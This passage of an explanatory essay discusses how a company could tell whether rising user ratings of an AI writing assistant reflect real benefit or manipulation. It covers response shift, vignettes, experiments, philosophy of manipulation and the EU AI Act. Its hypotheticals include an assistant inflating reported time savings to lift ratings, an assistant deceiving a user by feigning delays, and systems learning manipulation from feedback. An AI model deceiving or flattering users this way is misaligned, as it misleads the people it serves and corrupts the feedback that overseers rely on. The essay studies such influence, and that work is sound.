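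|---|---|---|
| Recalibration: the points on the scale mean something different | A man rates his back pain 5 out of 10. After a kidney stone shows him what severe pain is like, he rates the same back pain 3. | A user tries a much worse assistant at another firm and now gives the same help a 6 instead of a 5. |
| Reprioritisation: the parts matter to a different degree | After a car crash that permanently limits her movement, a woman's relationships matter more to her quality of life than her physical abilities. | A user cares more about speed and less about sounding like herself. |
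| Reconceptualisation: the thing itself means something different | After a depression, a patient counts exhaustion as part of mental health. | A user who thought of help as better sentences now also counts the number of words she writes. |

Each kind changes one of the three parts of a user's standard of judgement.

Correcting for response shift can reverse a study's result. In *Detecting response shift in health-related quality of life measurement*, 203 patients with high blood pressure filled in a health questionnaire before a community programme and again four weeks after attending it. Their social functioning appeared to improve, with an effect size of 0.25. After the researchers corrected for response shift, the effect size was −0.10, a slight decline. Their statistical model looks for answers that changed differently from the rest of the questionnaire. Such a model could miss the effect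 of a message that made users more generous on every question, because all the answers would change together.

A user can be wrong about how much time an assistant saves her, so a study also has to separate a changed belief from a changed standard and from a real benefit. Pain researchers mostly avoid this difficulty and concentrate on changes in a patient's standard, because she is usually the best judge of how much her back hurts.

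### Asking people to re-rate the past

Howard and colleagues proposed a remedy called the "then-test". After the course, participants rate themselves as they are now and then rate how they were before it, by their present standard. Because both ratings use the same standard, the difference between them should show how much participants really changed. The difference between the new rating of the past and the one they gave before the course should show how much their standard shifted.

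Suppose users of the writing assistant rated it 5.0 before the release and 6.2 some months after. The company asks them to re-rate the old version by their current standard, and they give it 5.6. By this method, the new version is better by 0.6 points, and the other 0.6 came from a more generous standard.

The then-test depends on people remembering the past accurately. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary patient called Bill, who sees his doctor six months after a prostate operation. Bill rates his health at 5 out of 10. Looking back, he rates his health six months ago at 9, and he thinks he told the doctor 6 at the time. The doctor's file records a 3, because Bill had been in pain and very anxious, and he has forgotten the anxiety. The ratings he gave at each visit show an improvement of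 2 points, but the then-test shows a decline of 4.

McPhail and Haines propose correcting the then-test for errors in the patient's memory of his earlier answer. Bill remembers a 6 instead of a 3, an error of 3 points, so his corrected change is −4 + 3 = −1. In their study of 101 older hospital patients, the simple change in ratings and the then-test differed by a clinically meaningful amount for 83% of patients before the correction and only 8% after it. They attribute much of the original disagreement to faulty memory.

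But the correction brings the two methods together almost automatically if patients give similar answers to the two questions about the past. The corrected change is

(now − re-rated past) + (remembered answer − original answer),

which is the same as

(now − original answer) + (remembered answer − re-rated past).

If a patient's remembered answer equals her re-rating of the past, the last bracket is zero and only the simple change is left. On a scale from 0 to 100, the patients rated their health at 63.2 on average when they entered hospital. At discharge, they re-rated their health at admission as 45.7 and thought they had originally answered 47.5. They may have forgotten how they felt, or they may have inferred their original answer by applying their new standard to the past. In the second case, the memory error was itself a result of response shift. Vanier and colleagues note that researchers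 disagree about this, and that some treat recall bias as a sign of response shift rather than a rival explanation.

Interviews give a more direct reason to doubt the then-test. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered questions before and after radiotherapy, including then-test questions about the week before the first interview. Patients referred to the same period as they had originally, and described it similarly, in only 60 of 162 then-test answers. One 78-year-old man described his life before his diagnosis, when he still felt healthy. The then-test is supposed to hold steady what patients compare themselves with, but they changed this more often between the two sets of questions on the final day (83 times) than between the first interview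 and the final one (70 times).

Correcting for a changed standard sometimes makes little difference. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, medical students rated their past performance slightly lower in retrospect than they had at the time, but using the retrospective ratings changed the measured gain from teaching by only 3.3% on average. Students who rate a particular skill may have less room to change their standard than patients who rate their whole quality of life. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, used the then-test but acknowledged that no valid method yet separates recalibration from errors of memory. To allow for some forgetting, it counted a shift as meaningful only if it was at least 10% of the scale.

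People who expect to have improved tend to remember their past as worse than it was, and users who know they have a "new and improved" version of the writing assistant may remember the old version the same way. They might re-rate it at 5.0 even though their standard has become more generous, and the then-test would show no shift. The company could reduce this bias by letting users try the old version again for a day before they re-rate it.

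### Rating the same described cases

Anchoring vignettes avoid the problem of memory by giving everyone the same cases to rate. Political scientists developed them to compare people who use a scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) cites the economist Amartya Sen on illness in India. People in the state of Kerala lived longest but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care was poor, reported the least. These reports alone would suggest that Bihar was the healthier state.

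In King and colleagues' example, respondents rate how much say they have in government, from "no say at all" (1) to "unlimited say" (5), and then rate several described people. One of these, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and thinks nobody in government cares. Suppose two respondents both give themselves a 3, but one gives Moses a 1 and the other gives him a 3. Only the first thinks she has more say than Moses, so their identical ratings mean different things. A researcher can correct for this by recording where each respondent places herself among the described people.

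The company could describe a user called Dana, whose assistant saves her 20 minutes a week but makes her reports sound less like her. It would ask users who see the messages and users who don't how glad Dana should be to have the assistant. Because the description states how much time Dana saves, users' false beliefs about their own time savings should not affect their answers. If users who see the messages say Dana should be more glad than the other users do, their standard has probably changed.

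Using several vignettes could also show how users' standards changed. Suppose one vignette describes a fast but bland assistant, and another describes a slower one that preserves the writer's style. If the messages raise users' ratings of both by 0.2, users have probably become more generous raters. If the fast one gains 0.4 and the slower one loses 0.2, users have probably come to care more about speed.

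King and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is response consistency, that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the described cases. This would fail if users felt loyal to their own assistant but not to Dana's. The second is vignette equivalence, that everyone understands a description the same way. Someone who has read every day about saved minutes might picture Dana's 20 minutes differently from someone who hasn't.

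Vignettes have worked less well for following the same people over time. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (2020), Topp, Heesen and colleagues had 100 patients with psoriasis or multiple sclerosis rate 16 short cases, and 93 rated them again three to six months later. The researchers expected a response shift because they had chosen patients whose health was likely to change. Individual patients often rated the same case quite differently the second time, but mostly in no consistent direction, and the average rating changed significantly for only three cases. Topp and colleagues concluded that vignettes might not be suitable for detecting response shift, at least with these patients and this questionnaire.

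This result is a good reason not to correct a user's score with her own vignette ratings. It is less of a problem when comparing large random groups, where individual fluctuations would mostly cancel out.

### A two-by-two experiment

The company released the improved suggestions and the messages together, so it has seen only two of the four combinations. It could try the other two by giving the improved suggestions to a random half of its users and, independently, the messages to a random half. The average ratings below, like all the results for the writing assistant in this section, are invented.

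| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Old suggestions | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Improved suggestions | 5.6 | 6.2 |

The messages and the improved suggestions each add 0.6 points, whether or not users also get the other, so half of the rise from 5.0 to 6.2 comes from the messages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and each of the four groups has 1,000 users, each effect would have a standard error of about 0.04, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

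The effects of the messages and the improved suggestions might not simply add together. Suppose the old suggestions got 5.0 without messages and 5.1 with them, and the improved suggestions got 5.2 without messages and 6.2 with them. The messages alone would add 0.1 points and the improved suggestions alone 0.2, and the other 0.9 would appear only when users had both. The company could report that the combination worked, but it could not divide the 0.9 between the two.

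Even the tidy result separates only the effects of two product features, the messages and the improved suggestions. The messages may have taught users something true, and the suggestions may have changed users' standard. If the new suggestions are brisker, for example, people who read them every day might come to like brisk prose. The experiment also works only if the company can switch off the suspected influence. It can easily remove a message that appears after a task, but praise within the assistant's explanations is harder to isolate. Li and colleagues suggest varying one response policy or memory setting while keeping the other features similar, which would at least let the company compare more and less flattering versions of the same explanations.

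### Whether the messages informed or misled

To find out what the messages did, the company needs to know how much time users actually save and how much they think they save. It could measure the actual saving in a timed trial and ask users in each group to estimate it. Three possible results for the old suggestions would all fit the rise in the rating from 5.0 to 5.6.

| What the messages did | True saving per week | Average estimate without messages | Average estimate with messages |
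|---|---|---|---|
| Informed users | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Misled users | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Changed something other than this belief | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

If the messages informed users, 5.6 is a better measure of the old suggestions' value to them than 5.0, which was too low. The company could then justifiably keep the messages. But it still shouldn't claim that the new version helps people 1.2 points more than the old one, because 0.6 of those points came from users noticing help they already had.

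If the messages misled users, the rating without messages is the better guide. The company could check this by disclosing the true figure and asking for new ratings, as in the information test. It should also check each user's error, since estimates of 0 and 20 minutes would average to the correct figure of 10.

The messages might both mislead users and change their standard. Vignettes could help measure how much each contributed. Suppose the company asks both groups to rate two assistants that are like their own, except that one saves Dana 12 minutes a week and the other saves her 25.

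| Who gives the rating | Dana saves 12 minutes | Dana saves 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Users without messages | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Users with messages | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Users without messages believe they save 12 minutes and rate their assistant at 5.0. Those with messages believe they save 25 minutes and rate theirs at 5.6. Users without messages would rate an assistant that saved 25 minutes at 5.4, so the false belief accounts for 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4 points of the rise. The remaining 5.6 − 5.4 = 0.2 points reflect the difference between the two groups' standards. The company could remove the 0.4 points by correcting the figure, but the other 0.2 might remain.

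This calculation uses the earlier formula, in which a rating is s(b(B)). The timed trial measures the benefit B, the users' estimates measure the belief b(B), and the vignettes show how the standard s turns a given belief into a rating. Time is only one part of the benefit, so a real study would need similar measures for the other parts. The vignette ratings would also have to match users' ratings of their own assistants as closely as they do here, which is a lot to expect.

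### Taking the assistant away

Someone who has used an assistant every day for two years may no longer know what working without it is like. A company could ask a random group of these users to stop using it for a month and then rate it again. If they still gave it a 6.2, it would be hard to argue that they approved of it only because they had forgotten the alternative.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had randomly chosen people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They spent more time with family and friends and watched more television alone. They reported higher wellbeing and became less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less. Allcott and colleagues suggest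 that the usual measures may therefore overstate what people gain from such a service.

The fall in valuations could mean that people learned they had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. Or they might have lost the habit of using it and needed it less than they had four weeks earlier, in which case their original valuation might have been accurate when they gave it. A lower rating after a break shows that approval depended on regular use, but not whether regular use had inflated the approval or made the product more useful.

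Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the design to AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and their software blocked more than thirty such services. Both groups knew they were in a withdrawal study, so they were less likely to differ only because one was trying to please the researchers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Working time did not differ significantly. Participants had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

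This suggests that a break can help users notice a drawback they had missed. A user of the writing assistant might realize, for example, that she used to enjoy asking a colleague to read her drafts. But a break may change what people say more than what they do. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group reported spending considerably less time on AI than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. Everyone in the study had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who valued it most may not have taken part.

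Taking an assistant away has its own effects, which can make the assistant look better or worse. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Participants were frustrated, underestimated how long tasks would take and put some off until the study ended. If they had rated the assistant during those four days, the rating might have been high simply because they had a backlog.

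Participants also began to judge their work differently. One, who normally had ChatGPT revise every English email to her professor, decided that her English did not have to be perfect. Several felt more pride in work they had done alone, and some became clearer about which skills mattered in their profession. A study that withdraws an assistant to recover users' original standard might therefore give them a new one, different from both the original and the one they held while using the assistant. Oh and colleagues had only ten participants, so they could not estimate how common such changes are, but the possibility complicates any rating taken after a break.

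The company could avoid many of these effects by withdrawing only the messages, since users would keep the assistant and nobody would fall behind with their reports. If their average fell from 6.2 to 5.6 within a few weeks, the messages had worked only while people kept seeing them. If it stayed at 6.2, the messages had made a lasting difference, which might be accurate knowledge, a persistent false belief or a changed standard.

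### Testing for expectations

In the two-by-two experiment, the improved suggestions appear to account for 0.6 points, but some of this might come from users expecting a new version to be better. Medical researchers control for expectations by giving some patients a placebo, and human-computer interaction researchers have tried the same with AI.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two online experiments with a word puzzle. Some participants read that an AI would adapt the task to signals from their bodies, but this was a placebo. The description raised their expectations, and in the second experiment participants also rated their performance more highly when they thought they had the AI. Their error rate did not change significantly.

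A writing-assistant company could run a similar test by telling a third group that it has the improved suggestions while leaving the old ones in place. If this group's rating rose from 5.0 to 5.2, up to 0.2 of the 0.6 points might be due to expectations. It would be more honest to tell everyone that they may receive either version, and to ask them at the end which one they think they had. Users may guess correctly if the improvement is obvious. Giving the comparison group a deliberately weaker version of the new assistant could make guessing harder, because the assistant would look new to everyone.

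Warning users not to expect much is probably not enough to remove the effect of their expectations. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants who were led to expect a fake AI system to do badly still responded faster and performed better when they believed they had it. This also makes a comparison with a sham assistant harder to interpret. If believing in the assistant makes someone write faster, she really does save time, even though the assistant's suggestions aren't the reason. To learn whether the suggestions improved, the company should subtract the expectation effect, but some of that effect may still benefit the user.

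### Standards recorded before use

A company can ask users to write down their standard before the assistant can influence it. Health researchers do something like this with the SEIQoL questionnaire. As *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* explains, patients name the five areas of life that matter most to their quality of life, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points between them by importance. If patients do this twice, researchers can see whether the areas or their weights have changed. The method alone cannot detect recalibration, because a patient might keep the same areas and weights but become stricter in rating how each is going.

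The consultant and the trainee who divided 100 points among four outcomes were using a similar method. To cover recalibration too, each could rate a few real edits to her own writing before the release, then rate them again some months later without seeing her first answers. These edits would act as personal vignettes and would be more realistic than a description of Dana, although the rater might remember some of them.

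A study could also ask people what their ideal would be. Near the start of term, Schmitt and colleagues had 110 psychology students rate their instructor and say how they would rate a perfect course. The students did both again around their first exam, 49 of them just after it and the rest in the class session before it. The researchers then compared three ways of detecting beta and gamma change. A method based on a then-test and one based on the statistical structure of the answers gave fairly similar results, but the method that used the ideal ratings gave rather different ones. The exam may not have changed the students' standards much, so this is a weak test of the methods. Still, the disagreement suggests that a company should not treat the result of a single method as a measurement of the shift.

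If a user writes down her standard, she can't later deceive herself by forgetting that she wanted something else. But this doesn't show that her first standard was better or complete, and writing it down could itself make her pay more attention to whatever she happened to include.

### Who asks the question

Even a well-designed experiment can give misleading results if the assistant collects the ratings. Users may answer politely because they feel they are talking to the thing they are judging, or rate it higher because they have just read that it saved them 25 minutes. Vanier and colleagues distinguish such response biases from response shift, because a person can give a more flattering answer without understanding the question any differently.

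A single sentence before a questionnaire may change the answers. Ran, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *A pre-illness reference reminder alters cross-sectional patient-reported outcome responses*, studied 244 hospital patients in China. An interviewer asked some of them to describe their current symptoms and to think about their health before they had the condition. These patients then rated their present health at 78.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 82.0 among those who received no reminder. They also reported more severe problems on most questions.

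The researchers didn't randomise patients but recruited one group in July and the other in August, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. They also had no objective measure of health to show which answers were more accurate. But the result makes it plausible that a message about minutes saved could raise a rating given a moment later, even if it had no lasting effect on the user's judgement.

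An outside research group could ask the same question by email on a day when users had not seen a message. The company could also randomise who asks. If the assistant got an average of 6.2 and the outside group got 5.9, the 0.3-point difference would depend on who asked or when. But a third party cannot undo months of influence, so a user who sincerely believes she saves 25 minutes a week will say so to anyone who asks.

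### Values and slow changes

All these methods work best when there is a correct answer to compare with. A stopwatch can show that a user's estimate of 25 minutes is wrong. A laboratory can check an instrument against a standard known to be accurate, but Vanier and colleagues point out that people who report on themselves are their own standard. If a user has come to care more about speed than about style, there is no correct answer to check her new priorities against.

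According to *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, the US National Research Council separates real changes in how people assess their lives, which come from adapting to new circumstances, from measurement errors due to a recalibrated scale. The man with the kidney stone gives his back pain a lower number although it feels the same, so it makes sense to correct for the change. The woman who values her relationships more after her accident does not seem to have made an error. Converting her rating back to her old priorities would mean judging her present life by what used to matter to her. Topp and colleagues likewise call it contestable whether response shifts are biases or desirable adaptations.

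In the example with Dana, users who received the messages rated an assistant that saves 25 minutes at 5.6, while the others rated it at 5.4. If further vignettes showed that the difference came from caring more about speed, the company would know that the messages had changed its users' values and how much that change affected the rating. It would still have two ratings for the same assistant, just as the trainee's old and new lists gave two totals.

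Many changes in values may also be too slow for an experiment to detect. Suppose the messages make users' standard more generous by 0.02 points a month. After three months the difference is 0.06, about the standard error of a comparison between two groups of 1,000 users. After three years it is 0.72, more than half of the rise from 5.0 to 6.2. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, whereas daily time spent on AI made no difference. This hints that long use matters, but they did not randomly assign account age, so long-standing users may have differed in other ways.

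Longer trials lose participants. Only 442 of Zhao and colleagues' 625 participants answered the survey two weeks after the experiment. In a trial lasting three years, users who disliked the writing assistant would probably leave first, and the average rating of those who remained could rise even if nobody changed their mind. Comparing heavy with light users avoids the wait but gives up the advantage of randomisation. Li and colleagues describe a four-week chatbot trial in which the assigned versions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavier use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

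The company could instead send no messages to a small random group of users for several years and compare their vignette ratings with everyone else's each year. This would detect a slow effect of its own messages. But those users would still read colleagues' reports and try other companies' assistants. One of Oh and colleagues' participants had once wondered why anyone would ask a language model something trivial, but now saw no limit to what people could ask. If standards are changing like this throughout a profession, they will change in both groups, and the comparison will show no difference.

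## What to conclude when the tests disagree

Suppose the company runs the studies it can and finds that users finish reports faster, readers like the reports better, and approval stays at 6.2 after an honest disclosure. But no user had asked for the messages, which for six months did not explain how the company counted minutes. The rise in approval passes the information and agreement tests but fails the process test. How much that failure matters depends on whether a legitimate process is required in its own right or is only evidence that users benefited.

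### Whether a legitimate process matters in itself

Someone who treats the process as evidence sees hidden influence as a warning sign, because people who hide their influence usually have something to gain from it, and nobody can correct the mistakes of an influence they don't know about. A food inspector distrusts a dirty kitchen in the same way, because dirty kitchens often produce unsafe food. She would still close the kitchen if a laboratory found that one meal was safe, but the dirt would be no reason to throw that meal away. Similarly, once the company has timed the reports and shown them to independent readers, it has better evidence than the fact that the influence was hidden.

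The argument for requiring a legitimate process in its own right relies on examples where the benefit is clear. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into staying away. Irving was probably right to do this if he had no other way to help her. Yet it would have been better to help her without manipulation, which is hard to explain if manipulation is bad only when it leads to harm. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that something counts against it even if other considerations outweigh it. Few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target.

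Massimo Renzo uses the case of Irving and Tonya to explain what is wrong with manipulating people for their own good. Irving makes Tonya's success his goal but doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Robert Noggle instead argues that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, such as false beliefs or misplaced guilt, and is bad because mistakes are bad. One worry about Noggle's account is that people often experience manipulation as a violation, which seems worse than being led into error.

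Other philosophers doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sarah Buss points out that it usually leaves the choice with its target, and that people could reasonably accept much of it, such as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, because he counts so much everyday tact as manipulation. Sophie Gibert thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If Gibert is correct, critics of the messages would have to name the right the messages infringed, which is easier if the minutes were false than if they were accurate but unrequested.

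Deceptive placebos raise the same question in medicine. Suppose a doctor gives a patient with back pain a sugar pill and calls it a new painkiller. She sleeps better, goes back to work and is grateful. Someone who values honesty only for its results can still support a general rule against this, because doctors may misjudge who will benefit, and patients who find out may stop trusting real medicines. The disagreement remains only for a patient who certainly benefits and never finds out. Those who value honesty only for its results would say nothing went wrong, while others would object that she agreed to take a painkiller and never had a chance to decide about the sugar pill. Our reactions to this case may be unreliable, since no real doctor could be so certain.

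Both sides are partly right, because a company can use approval in two ways. If it uses the 6.2 to measure how much the assistant helps, a bad process is only a reason to doubt the number, and good outcome data can remove the doubt. But the company might also cite the 6.2 as permission to keep influencing its users the same way. The patient's gratitude for her sleep was not consent to being deceived, and data on how well she sleeps cannot make it consent. To get permission, the company has to tell users what it is doing and ask them.

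### Four users who divide the views

Four imaginary users have all raised their ratings of a writing assistant from 5 to 6.

Ines's assistant pretends to be busy for a minute before it helps with a paragraph, so that she will draft it herself. Even with the delays, she finishes her reports faster than before, and they are better. She also writes better without help and enjoys her work more. If she learned that the assistant was pretending, she would be amused and still give it a 6.

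Omar asked his assistant how to write more. It recommended working late in the evening, when he is most productive, and accurately described the risk to his health. He now sleeps five hours a night and his blood pressure has risen. Although he knows why, he still gives the assistant a 6.

Lena has come to enjoy thinking aloud with her assistant. Her reports take as long as they used to, and readers notice no difference.

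The assistant accurately tells Viktor that his reports are quicker and better. He then learns that the company worded these messages to raise its ratings, and he lowers his own rating to 3.

| User | Later-verdict view | Process test | Information test | Agreement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Passes | Fails, because the assistant deceived her | Passes | Passes |
| Omar | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails, because his health is worse |
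| Lena | Passes | Unclear, because she could have stopped but did not set out to acquire the taste | Passes | No result, because there is no outcome to measure |
| Viktor | Fails, because his latest rating is 3 | Fails, because the company hid its aim | Fails | Outcomes support the earlier 6 and not the 3 |

Ines has been manipulated, but this is not a case of manipulated endorsement, because the benefit really did rise. The company can count her rating of 6 as a sign that the assistant helps. It should still tell users about the delays and let them switch the delays off, because other users might not forgive the trick as Ines would.

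The dispute about Omar is mainly over who decides what is good for him. On the later-verdict view, he may trade sleep for work if he likes, as many people do. On the agreement test, his score of 6 would be poor evidence of benefit if, before he started, his priority had been his health, though that would not entitle the company to overrule him. It also would not show that the assistant manipulated him, since honest advice can turn out badly.

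Lena's pleasure seems to deserve some weight even though nobody can check it. A strict supporter of the agreement test would give it none, but would then have to dismiss a love of jazz for the same reason. With no outcomes to go on, the company has to rely more on how her taste formed, even if it cares about that process only as evidence. If the assistant called all her ideas brilliant, her enjoyment may be little more than a liking for praise. If it asked questions that made her ideas clearer to her, the company has more reason to take her word for it.

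Viktor's rating of 3 reflects his resentment of the company, since his reports haven't got worse. If the company took the rating as a judgment of the suggestions, it might withdraw the part of the product that worked and keep the messages that offended him.

### Adding up the results

The company can combine the three tests as it would any other evidence. Suppose it initially considers a rise equally likely to be genuine (caused by more benefit) or manipulated. Suppose also that 90% of genuine rises pass each test, compared with 40% of manipulated ones. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out honest mistakes and rises with several causes.

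Each pass multiplies the odds that the rise is genuine by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. The company can multiply these factors together if the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether the rise is genuine, knowing one test's result doesn't help us predict the others.

| Tests passed | Odds of a genuine rise | Probability of a genuine rise |
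|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 ≈ 11.4 | 92% |
| Two | 2.25 × 2.25 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.84 | 46% |
| One | 2.25 ÷ 6 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.06 | 6% |
| None | 1 ÷ 216 ≈ 0.005 | 0.5% |

A majority vote among the tests would therefore be a mistake. If a rise passes two tests and fails one, the odds that it is genuine are slightly below even, because on these numbers genuine rises rarely fail a test.

In practice, the tests would have different pass rates. Few companies ask permission before they add a feature, so perhaps only 50% of genuine rises pass the process test, compared with 30% of manipulated ones. Failing it would multiply the odds that a rise is genuine by only 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71. The company with the mixed result would have odds of 2.25 × 2.25 × 0.71 ≈ 3.6, or a probability of 78%. Before running the tests, the company should estimate how often a good product would fail each one.

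The 92% figure also assumes that the three tests are independent. If they always pass or fail together, the second and third results add nothing to the first, so the odds stay at 2.25 and the probability is only about 69%. If they pass or fail together in half of all cases and are independent in the rest, three passes give a probability of about 78%.

### How one influence can pass every test

An assistant that shapes its users' beliefs, habits and choice of measures could make all three tests wrong at once. After six months of messages about minutes saved, a user may think that 20 minutes a week is a lot, so learning the true figure doesn't lower her rating. She may also be out of practice at writing alone, so she keeps using the assistant and does badly in any trial without it. If a researcher asks her which outcomes matter and whether she minds the messages, she chooses time and says she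 has grown fond of them.

Each of these results depends partly on the same months of influence, so they are not fully independent confirmations. Ammann describes a related effect in which people who have a number for something they care about tend to pay less attention to whatever it leaves out, which makes them less likely to notice that the number is incomplete. A user who watches her minutes may not notice that her reports have become dull, just as a student who watches her grade average may neglect her curiosity.

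Dependence can be worse when it affects only the manipulated rises. Suppose a manipulated rise passes either all three tests or none, while genuine rises still pass or fail each test independently. The chance of three passes is then 0.4 for a manipulated rise and 0.9³ = 0.729 for a genuine one. After three passes, the odds that the rise is genuine are only about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 65%, which is lower than after a single pass. This is because each added test gives a genuine rise another chance to fail, while a manipulated rise that passes one test passes them all.

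This can happen without anyone planning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a product's interface and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour. It could end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. A company that released only versions that passed the three tests would be selecting in a similar way, and some of those versions would be manipulations that happened to pass. If, as a result, 80% of manipulated rises passed each test, three independent passes would raise the probability of real benefit from 50% to only 59%.

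To keep the tests more independent, the company needs evidence that the assistant could not have influenced. It could use priorities that users wrote down before the release, judgments from readers who have never seen the messages, and internal documents that show why the company introduced the messages. It should also leave at least one test out when deciding which versions to release.

### Weighing the two mistakes

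A well-founded probability isn't enough to settle what the company should do, because the company could err in either direction. If it accepts manipulated approval, it will keep the messages and may train the next version on the ratings they produced. Users' standards may then move further, and the company will take 6.2 as the normal score in the next survey, making any harm harder to see with each release.

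If the company rejects genuine approval, it may remove something that was teaching people. The second of Ammann's two risks is that AI systems will prevent legitimate changes like this in what people value. In one of Ammann's examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it recommends only what suits the values he already has, he is less likely to discover something he would have come to love. Ammann argues that blocking such changes can be a moral harm. We would object to a society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them, because it would deprive them of a say in who they become. People have also often been wrong about what is valuable, and they need the freedom to find this out.

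A company would routinely make this mistake if it discounted every rise in approval that came with a change in users' standards. It would reject the flattering messages, but also any feature that taught users to write more simply. The unanimity rule had the same fault, because it let a pupil veto her writing teacher.

If the company can put a rough cost on each mistake, it can work out how sure it needs to be. Let A be the cost of accepting a manipulated rise and R the cost of rejecting a genuine one. Accepting is the better choice when the probability of a genuine rise is above

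A / (A + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for accepting the approval is a 50% probability that the benefit is real. If accepting manipulated approval is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. Passing three independent tests would then be enough, because it puts the probability at 92%, but passing three tests that always pass or fail together would not, because it puts the probability at only 69%. The company's decision could therefore depend on whether the tests are independent, which it may never have checked.

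The harm from a wrong conclusion depends on the product. Messages that overstate how many minutes someone saves on reports do limited damage, but a companion chatbot that persuades lonely people they need nobody else could do a great deal. The company can restore a feature it wrongly removed, but if it wrongly keeps one, it may not be able to restore the standard by which a user once judged the assistant. That is a reason for caution about keeping the feature, though users who miss out on a good one may not get another chance to benefit from it.

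The company should not decide alone how serious each kind of mistake would be, because it profits from accepting high ratings and mostly does not bear the harm if they are wrong. It also doesn't have to accept or reject the whole 1.2 points. It could keep the new suggestions, make the messages optional, and stop advertising the 6.2 rating until it knows more.

### A law that requires both a bad technique and harm

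Lawmakers can make the same two mistakes, and the European Union has chosen a rule that makes it hard to condemn legitimate influence. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. The table shows each part of the wording and how it applies to the writing assistant, assuming that the assistant's messages overstate the minutes saved.

| What the ban requires | Wording of Article 5(1)(a) | The inflated messages |
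|---|---|---|
| A product or its use | For an AI system, "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" | Yes |
| An improper technique | The system "deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Possibly, because the figures mislead users |
| Distorted behaviour | "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour", whether "of a person or a group of persons" | Possibly, if users renew subscriptions because of the figures |
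| Impaired judgement | "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | Possibly |
| A different decision | "thereby causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" | Possibly, for the same renewals |
| Serious harm | "in a manner that causes or is reasonably likely to cause", to "that person, another person or group of persons", what the Act calls "significant harm" | Probably not |

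The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The trick played on Ines would be legal under this article because it did her no harm. The advice to Omar would also be legal, even if the damage to his health were serious, because the assistant persuaded him openly and accurately.

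The guidelines do not require anyone to have intended the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people give it better feedback when it uses them. The guidelines also describe an informed decision in terms close to the information test, saying that people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. On this reading, a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree.

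Requiring significant harm makes sense in a law with such heavy penalties. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the guidelines call for a narrow reading partly for that reason. But the same standard would be far too lenient for deciding whether to believe the 6.2. The company can discount a rating or stop sending a message without showing that anybody suffered serious harm.

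The ban may also miss slow changes in what people want. When the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that it covered distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences. An AI system could change someone's preferences now and affect what she does only much later, when the connection would be hard to prove. They proposed extending the ban to systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. The final wording still refers to behaviour and decisions. Amendments that the Council of the EU (2026) published in July added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but left the ban on manipulation unchanged.
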